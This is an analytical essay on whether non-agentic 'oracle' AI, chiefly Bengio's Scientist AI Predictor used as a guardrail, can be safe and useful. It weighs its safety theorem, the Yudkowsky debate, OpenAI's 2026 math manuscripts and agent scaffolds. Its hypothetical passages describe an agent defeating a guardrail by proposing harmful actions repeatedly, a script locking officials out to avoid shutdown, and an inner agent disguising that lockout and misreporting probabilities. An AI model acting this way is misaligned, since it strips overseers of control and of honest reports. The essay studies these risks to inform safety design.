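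If C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Assuming C_bad is finite, the proof takes a few lines. Whether the theorem is reassuring depends on the size of the two factors, which nobody can currently calculate for a real system.

### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. To allow this, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

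They give a geometric version in an appendix. Think of a Predictor's errors as an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m concern H. On average, a share m/d of the arrow's squared length lies in those m dimensions. If a Predictor is dangerous only when this share is at least some larger number v, then the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most

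exp( −(d/2) · [ v log(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)) ] )

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them harmful, and v = 0.5, the fraction is about 10⁻³⁵⁰. A real Predictor gives probabilities for far more than 1,000 queries, so the fraction could be even smaller.

But a neural network's errors aren't independent, because they come from shared internal numbers. If a network misunderstood how emotional dependence develops, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in a million had this misunderstanding, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, however many messages the harm required. The researchers recognise that the geometric estimate can fail when harmful errors lie along directions the network easily drifts in.

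R_shell also has to be small in the bands that contain very accurate Predictors. The relevant fraction is how many are dangerous among the extremely rare random networks that predict well, so it isn't enough that a typical random network is too incompetent to carry out a plan. One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described drawing random internal numbers until a network with low loss turns up, and doubted that people would consider this safer than gradient descent. This procedure gets no feedback from consequences, and its C_bad is 1 because it leaves the fractions within each band unchanged, so its safety depends entirely on R_shell.

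The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only if danger happens to correlate with something that does influence training, such as the size of the updates or the shape of the loss around a network. To test this, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with similar loss to see whether these features correlate with some proxy for danger. If they do, C_bad may be large.

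People could test a claim that R_shell is small by searching a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but random sampling can't establish a fraction as small as 10⁻³⁵⁰, so a search that found none would not prove it.

The researchers also offer a simpler argument that needs neither factor. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. The theorem is meant to cover the period before the Predictor gets close to the posterior. But both arguments require the guardrail to work over many answers as well as for each one. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of H by just under 0.1. If these effects add up, they would raise the probability of H from one in a million to about 2%, even though every answer could have passed a threshold of 0.1.

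### What lies outside the theorem

The theorem addresses only the risk that a Predictor develops hidden goals or behaves as if it had them. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact, and how to defend against people who craft queries or data to mislead the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

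The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would happen. If recipe A has a fatal side effect but no record contains evidence of it, the posterior does not reflect the danger, and a Predictor that recommends the recipe counts as safe.

The same limit affects the argument about agents inside hypotheses. The prior favours short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction does, so the posterior could give weight to a theory in which a hidden agent produces the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory would also predict the agent's harmful acts, so the guardrail would withhold answers. This works if the theory reveals what the agent will do. If the theory made the agent look harmless until an important forecast, the posterior itself could be wrong, and the result would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

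Contextualization is another gap, because the paper lists what this step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. For example, if the program files a manufacturer's trial results as direct measurements, the manufacturer can write false facts into the dataset, but filing them as claims leaves the Predictor fewer plain facts from which to learn what a factual statement means. The design treats doubtful material as a claim by default, so it relies heavily on the Predictor to handle factual statements well in fields where it has seen few of them.

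### Hidden goals and unspoken beliefs

According to the argument from learned search, training only for accuracy could still produce an inner optimiser. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whatever causes a dangerous pattern of errors. A dangerous Predictor must deviate from the posterior in a coordinated way, whether its errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues have argued that such Predictors are rare in every band.

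This reply shows where an inner optimiser would enter the calculation, but not that one is unlikely. If a general search is a compact way to predict well, many accurate Predictors may contain one, and training may favour those that do. Most such searches might be harmless, since a search could have better predictions as its only aim. To rely on the theorem, we need a further reason to think that few of them aim at anything else, and evidence about this would have to come from trained networks.

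A related objection is that a network may have beliefs that its outputs don't reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of uncovering them "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues say that their design partly addresses it, because the Explainer must put its intermediate statements into words and the Predictor must give each a probability. Training penalises sets of probabilities that contradict each other, so a false argument for recipe A would be hard to keep consistent with the Predictor's other probabilities. They concede that beliefs that can't be put into words could remain hidden in the network, and for that case they again rely on the argument that dangerous patterns of error are rare.

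The Predictor might also fail in a more ordinary way, by learning to treat "Recipe A protects against the virus" as if it meant "Experts would conclude that recipe A protects against the virus." The two readings give different answers only when the experts are wrong, which is when a better answer would be most valuable. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the correct reading because its interpretation of the words must fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by asking the Predictor both whether a claim is true and whether people say it is.

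For the same reason, they don't start from an existing language model, whose training on ordinary text might have taught it to imitate people. They accept that retraining an existing model on contextualized data could still provide evidence about the method. Such experiments would be cheaper, but they would not test the claim that starting from random weights avoids inherited goals.

### Science without acting on the world

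*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design gives up too much ability. Like Gwern, it predicts that systems that seek out their own information will stay ahead of those that can't. It adds that correlations are not enough to work out what causes what without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions.

A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on what people have written would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. But the records can also include experiments that people have run. A table of patients randomly assigned recipe A contains information about causation, no matter who assigned the treatment. The author's objection is strongest when nobody has run the experiment that would settle the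 question.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right. People or the scaffold can still use its probabilities to choose an experiment. The summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already proposed turning predictions into experimental designs this way in 2025.

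Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold search databases, run simulations and use other tools. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward it only for making the current answer more accurate. The component can then direct the inquiry without being rewarded for its effects on people or laboratories. They also argue that contextualized text keeps all the information in the original, so a good Predictor should be able to do whatever a language model can do with the original text. They have not shown that training achieves this in practice or what resources that would take.

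The commenter who described drawing networks at random also argued that agency is probably useful for tasks such as curing cancer, so a system trained with less of it may need more computation to reach the same ability. If more computation also makes hidden agents more likely, some of the safety benefit of training with less agency is lost. The commenter didn't know which effect would be larger and thought the answer might depend on the ability required.

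### When the agent is in the scaffold

A Predictor that never acts can still be part of a system that acts. The summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes someone asking the Predictor how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues reply that any agency in the scaffold around the Predictor is explicit, so people can audit it, whereas a goal inside a neural network is hard to find. They leave the safety of such agents to future work.

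One critic in the discussion of the 2025 proposal thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic's example was a network that sorts chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player if someone labels its outputs "moves". The critic also thought people could easily build an agent around an oracle by accident. Another participant defended the distinction by comparing two extremes of training. This participant argued that a system that learns from a score based only on its answers is much less likely to become an agent than one that learns from a company's share price over several years. The participant added that, except for self-fulfilling forecasts, an oracle's answers don't depend on how people plan to respond, as in the test with two recipes.

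The critic agreed that the proposals probably reduce agency, but expected them to fail with superhuman systems. For example, a model that had learned to predict deceptive agents might apply the idea of deception to itself. Neither side had experiments showing how likely this is.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different danger, that the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent. The Predictor in the 2026 paper assigns probabilities to statements and doesn't write plans, but the Explainer or another program could give it plans to rate. The guardrail would then have to identify building the agent as dangerous. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and none about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Taken literally, the restriction on questions about agents would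 also exclude asking whether factory managers will deliver a vaccine on time.

LawZero's main near-term plan is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. The agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch (an example from *AI Safety*, 2026). The Predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the chance is too high. A system without goals suits this role because a monitor with goals of its own might let a dangerous action through.

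Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to a mathematical proof system, in which an untrusted prover supplies arguments and a reliable verifier checks them. The comparison is imperfect because a program that checks formal proofs never accepts a wrong one, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities and will sometimes be mistaken. An agent that can try repeatedly may find those mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that proposes 10,000 of them, each with an independent chance of approval, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal and its errors aren't coordinated, because the agent can find errors by searching for them.

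People could limit the number of proposals or shut the agent down after a few refusals. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with other controls that are partly independent of it, so that an action that exploits a mistake in one control still has to pass the others.

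## What an oracle would have to answer to save the world

A guardrail such as a reliable Predictor protects people only from agents whose operators install it. The owner of a safe oracle might therefore want an answer that protects people from everyone's agents, including those without a guardrail. Arbital's theorem machine was safe, but nobody knew how to get such an answer from it. Other oracles might provide one, depending on what kind of answer people need and whether they can check it.

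### Five kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | Example from the epidemic | Who can check it | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | This software never orders more than the safe dose | A proof-checking program, once people have stated the claim formally | What to prove and how to use it |
| Design | A molecule that blocks the virus | Laboratories that make and test it | Whether to test, produce and use it |
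| Forecast | The number of people who will be ill in March | Anyone, but only afterwards | Which option to choose |
| Plan | A programme for ending the epidemic | Experts, for the parts they understand | Whether to follow it |
| Continued steering | A new order every day until the epidemic ends | Nobody in advance, because each order depends on later ones | Whether to keep obeying |

A formal proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A computer can check every step, even if no person could have found the proof.

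A design takes longer to check because somebody has to build it. A laboratory might find out within days that a molecule doesn't block a virus, but a side effect that appears after ten years will take that long to discover unless people understand the molecule well enough to predict it.

A forecaster's record is little help in judging its forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose an oracle gives each of 100 independent laboratory projects a 1% chance of releasing a virus, and the real chance is 3%. We would expect three releases instead of one, but about one time in five we would see no more than one, and the oracle's record would look fine.

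A plan combines designs and forecasts, and its parts can interact in ways that no expert in a single field would notice. If the machine gives instructions continually, users can read each one, but the reason for today's may lie in those planned for next month. Users can refuse, but if they can't tell which instructions are safe to refuse, they are mostly carrying out the machine's decisions.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks nobody could check the answer

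Yudkowsky has long objected that a safe question-answerer wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he recalls naming this problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He writes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

As in his debate with Ngo, he assumes that the first people with a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building one, which he calls a "pivotal use". His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it only to show roughly how much power the task would take. He thinks an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay the danger, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.

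He also holds that people couldn't check an answer this powerful. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If people already knew how to stop dangerous AI, they could do it without the machine.
2. A sufficient answer therefore relies on things that the machine has worked out and people don't know.
3. People who don't know those things can't predict everything that will follow from the answer.
4. They therefore can't confirm that it is safe before they act on it.

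Yudkowsky compares such an answer to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even after seeing the whole design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws that nobody knew then.

But people can often check answers they could not have found. Few people can find the prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, the thirteenth-century reader could build the air conditioner and feel that it cools the air, though this would not show whether its coolant is poisonous.

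The argument is strongest for answers that people can try only once and at full scale, such as releasing tiny machines to destroy the world's GPUs. It is much weaker for a vaccine, which people can test on a few volunteers first. Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that vaccines don't stop anyone from building AI. Checkable answers refute his claim only if one of them would also be enough to save the world.

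### Checks against mistakes and checks against an opponent

A check must be more thorough if the machine is trying to get past it. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing with an unaligned human who is as smart as us and trying to fool us, and says we couldn't guarantee all the effects of that person's plan.

Suppose a machine prints vaccine designs and a laboratory tests them. Of the designs it could print, 1,000 pass the tests and work safely, and another 100 pass but cause harm years later. A machine that picks at random among the designs that pass will print a harmful one about 9% of the time. An agent that wants to cause the harm and can identify those 100 designs will print one every time.

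Suppose the laboratory adds a test that catches 90 of the 100 harmful designs. The random picker's rate of harm falls to about 1%, but the agent chooses one of the ten harmful designs the test misses, so its rate is still 100%. Imperfect checks can therefore make a non-agentic oracle much safer while doing little against a capable agent. This is a reason to care about separability even if people intend to check every answer.

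The 9% figure assumes that nothing else in the request favours the harmful designs. If users ask for the cheapest vaccine and the harmful designs are the cheapest, a planner that does not aim to cause harm will also print one of them every time, much as the planning oracle printed the plan to seal off infected towns.

### Asking for research on safe agents

An oracle might not need to stop other developers if it could help them build safe agents. Karnofsky suggested something like this when he proposed that people use a tool to test an agent's utility function before building the agent. Fornasiere and colleagues also want a trustworthy verifier to check the work of a stronger system that nobody has to trust. These proposals require many modest answers, and people can examine each one before they use the next.

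Research results also spread more easily than guardrails. A company might refuse to let a rival's software approve its agents' actions but gladly adopt a training method that makes them more reliable. A safe method only helps, though, if companies give up little by using it. Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* that discovering a system's plan to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build an equally capable system without such a plan. If one company then declines to run the system, he argues, another will run something similar.

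People can't check all alignment research the way they check a formal proof. The theorem about Scientist AI is easy to check, for example, but its bound depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate. An oracle could supply many correct theorems like this and still leave developers unsure whether a given network is safe. Developers would also need measurements of real networks, and some way to know that those measurements still apply as the networks become more capable.

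### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They illustrate how checking works when a machine produces many answers. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

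A day later, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others. One of the three had a sign error, and the other two depended on its construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that no computer has checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

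Even when OpenAI was confident in a proof, it still needed checking. Earlier in the year, the company had attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but they rejected one proof that OpenAI had been confident in.

People also have to check that a computer-verified proof matches the written one. In September, OpenAI released a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may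 have found two different proofs.

The mismatch may be harmless in that case, but it would matter a lot in a proof that an AI system is safe. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but people have to check that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove. "This system will not harm anyone" is far harder to define than the motion of a fluid.

Some of the manuscripts are also nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof that a computer has checked is enough for people who only need to know whether a theorem is true, but not for people who need the ideas behind it to build something else.

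Outsiders don't know how agentic the system was. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can reproduce the results with the model. By contrast, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a large swarm of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

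The word "agent" in these reports doesn't settle whether the model chose its outputs for their effects on the world. OpenAI has not released the model or the prompts, so nobody outside the company can test this. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model set some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. If they are right, the model also decided what to prove, which people usually do. Infobae says that OpenAI did not answer a question about whether the model set the problems.

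We therefore can't tell from the manuscripts whether research mathematics requires an agent. They do show that people can rely on a theorem without settling that question, since a correct formal proof is equally good evidence whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky also challenged Ngo to name theorems whose proofs would save the world, and the manuscripts don't identify any. Solving hundreds of open problems may speed up mathematics and computer science without making it harder to build a dangerous agent.

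### Services in place of one general agent

People who need more than proofs might try to get plans and designs from a system in which no single part is a general agent. Drexler proposed such a system, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can gradually automate the work of building AI. If somebody needs a service that doesn't exist, other services develop it.

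In Drexler's picture, the collection of AI services is general because it can extend itself to any task, even if each service is narrow. People can also ask for agents, but Drexler regards them as one class of product, not as "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*).

A service delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time, according to LessWrong's entry on the idea. For the epidemic, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic, and a third arrange production. People could test the toxicity service on known poisons without understanding how the first service generates molecules. They could also look for errors at each handover between services.

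But "service", like "oracle", describes what a system delivers, not how it works. The Alignment Forum's version of the entry counts both superintelligent translation and reinforcement-learning agents that work in separate episodes as services. A service can therefore contain an agent that has short-term aims, or one that has only behaved so far as if it did.

Limiting each task also doesn't limit the system as a whole. Suppose a coordinating service has one hour each day to decide which other services to run to end the epidemic. After six months, it has made about 180 bounded decisions in pursuit of one distant outcome. If people make those decisions instead, they keep control but slow the system down.

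Some jobs also provide too few examples to train a specialized system. Developers can train a translation service on millions of sentences, but countries have run very few emergency vaccination campaigns. A machine that managed one well would have to apply what it had learned from other kinds of work. That makes a general system more attractive for the tasks where continued steering is most useful. Drexler gives a good account of how general ability could be spread across many systems, but it doesn't follow that the most capable arrangement will always be spread out.

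### Control inside and outside the model

Many current AI agents already consist of a learned model and a separate scaffold that turns the model's text into actions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the boundary between the two. In a strongly divided system, the scaffold controls which tools the model may use, what is kept in its memory, how often it may retry a failed step and when it must stop.

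The division lets engineers record every action, limit access to tools and test code in an isolated environment. It also has costs:

- Everything the software needs to know has to pass through text or similar symbols, which can leave out important information such as how uncertain the model is.
- Small changes to the software can greatly alter what the system does. A model may seem weak until somebody improves the scaffold, so a safety test with the old scaffold can underestimate it.
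- The reasons that the model writes down may not be the ones that determined its output.

Systems that only advise people do not act directly, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that they can still exert control through their advice. A system influences a decision by selecting which options to mention, and people who usually accept its recommendations may stop checking them.

We can't tell from this boundary how developers trained the model behind it, which could be a plain text predictor or a model that has learned from rewards for distant results. According to the paper, the boundary is also likely to weaken. When developers train models on long sequences of tool use, the models learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors. Rules that engineers could once read and edit become part of the network's weights, even though the software around the model looks the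 same.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) analyses the same division mathematically. An ordinary program, the controller, decides what to ask an oracle. The paper compares a passive oracle, which always draws its response to a given question from the same distribution, with an "agentic" one, which can pursue a goal on its own or has access to an environment such as a set of files.

Wang proves that a controller with a passive oracle can reproduce the behaviour of a system with an agentic oracle, so that every effect on the environment has the same probability in both. The proof assumes a complete description of the agentic oracle as a program that calls the passive one. Wang admits that this assumption is often unrealistic for commercial systems, which may rely on private tools and memory.

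The passive arrangement can cost more. Suppose the vaccination campaign requires 100 decisions, a report of 1,000 tokens arrives before each, and every decision depends on all the reports so far. A passive oracle remembers nothing between questions, so the controller has to send the whole history each time:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

An oracle that remembers reads each report once, for a total of 100,000 tokens, about 50 times fewer than an oracle without memory. If consulting a remembered token takes a tenth as much computation as reading a new one, the total is equivalent to reading 595,000 new tokens, which is still about eight times fewer. Wang's result concerns tasks that require the full history rather than a summary. For many real tasks the controller could send a summary, so the difference would be smaller.

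Memory isn't the same as a preference about the world, but Wang's calculation gives developers a reason to move the record of a long task from readable notes into the model's internal state. Keeping the record in notes that people can inspect would be less efficient.

Acting on the environment adds the risk of what Wang calls goal loss, an action that makes the goal unreachable, such as destroying the only samples of a virus. If each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of causing goal loss, the chance of avoiding it throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If people review the actions and block half of those that would cause goal loss, the chance rises to about 61%. After a mistake by a passive oracle, people usually need only ask another question. This difference favours letting a machine make the reversible decisions and leaving the irreversible ones to people, provided someone can tell them apart.

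### An agent made from parts that are not agents

Wang's proof seems to support the common objection that taking agency out of the model only moves it to another part of the system. If the two systems have exactly the same effects, a bad plan harms people just as much when the model is passive.

Suppose a script queries a Predictor every morning for the probability that each available order would end the epidemic, then carries out the order with the highest probability. Officials decide to switch the script off. The Predictor gives "lock the officials out of the computer" a probability of 0.95 and "let them switch the script off" 0.90, so the script locks them out.

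The Predictor reports probabilities, and the script picks the largest. Neither part has an interest in its own survival, but together they still resist being switched off, as an agent trying to end the epidemic might.

The difference appears when an engineer tries to prevent this. She can read the script and see that it considers only the epidemic. She can ask the Predictor which orders would make the script harder to switch off, and remove those orders from the list. A Predictor that doesn't choose its answers for their effects will answer as accurately as before, even though its answer will make the script less likely to end the epidemic.

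An agent inside the model could foresee the same repair. If it wanted above all to end the epidemic, it would have reason to describe the lockout as a routine security update, or to report a low probability that the lockout would interfere with the officials. The engineer would then rely on information from the system she was trying to correct.

So the objection is right about the harm that the whole system can do, but moving the agent does have other effects. When the goal is in a short script, people can find it more easily and change it without opposition from the model that understands the world. They still have to think of the right questions, and a list of thousands of possible orders might include software changes whose effects nobody has described. The advantage also shrinks as training moves more decisions from the script into the model.

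### The demand for systems that act

Gwern predicted that customers would prefer agents to tools, and much of today's AI work fits this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples of long projects carried out by AI systems. One system translated a 500,000-line code base into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. People want the finished program or repair more than advice on how to produce it. They use coding agents such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code although, as Wang observes, they may not know how the system spent its computation, even after it finishes.

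Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They add that tasks still requiring humans could become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Checking an oracle's answers is such a task. If an answer costs a few dollars and an expert needs a month to review it, a company will be tempted to skip the review.

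Proofs are less exposed to this pressure because computers can do most of the checking. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. No similar program can check a plan for running a country's hospitals. As answers become easier to produce, people will be most tempted to act on unchecked answers when they need plans or continued steering, where mistakes are hardest to find.

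None of this shows that oracles can't do the same cognitive work. A customer could ask for the translated code, inspect it and install it by hand, and might use an agent only because it saves an afternoon. Commercial success would be evidence that the work requires an agent if developers had tried equally hard to get the same results without one and failed, but companies that sell agents don't run that experiment. Their sales are evidence only of what people are likely to build.

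Competition affects how much an oracle would have to do. In a world without dangerous agents, a machine that designed vaccines would be worth having for the vaccines alone. When many companies are building agents, an oracle can reduce the danger from them only if its answers change what other people do. It might find a safe training method that costs no more than the usual one, or produce evidence that convinces governments to restrict agents. Yudkowsky dismisses efforts to improve public debate with AI, because he thinks they would not stop the next developer. So his claim that no checkable answer would be enough depends partly on a prediction about how governments and companies would respond to one, as well as on what a machine can work out or a person can verify.
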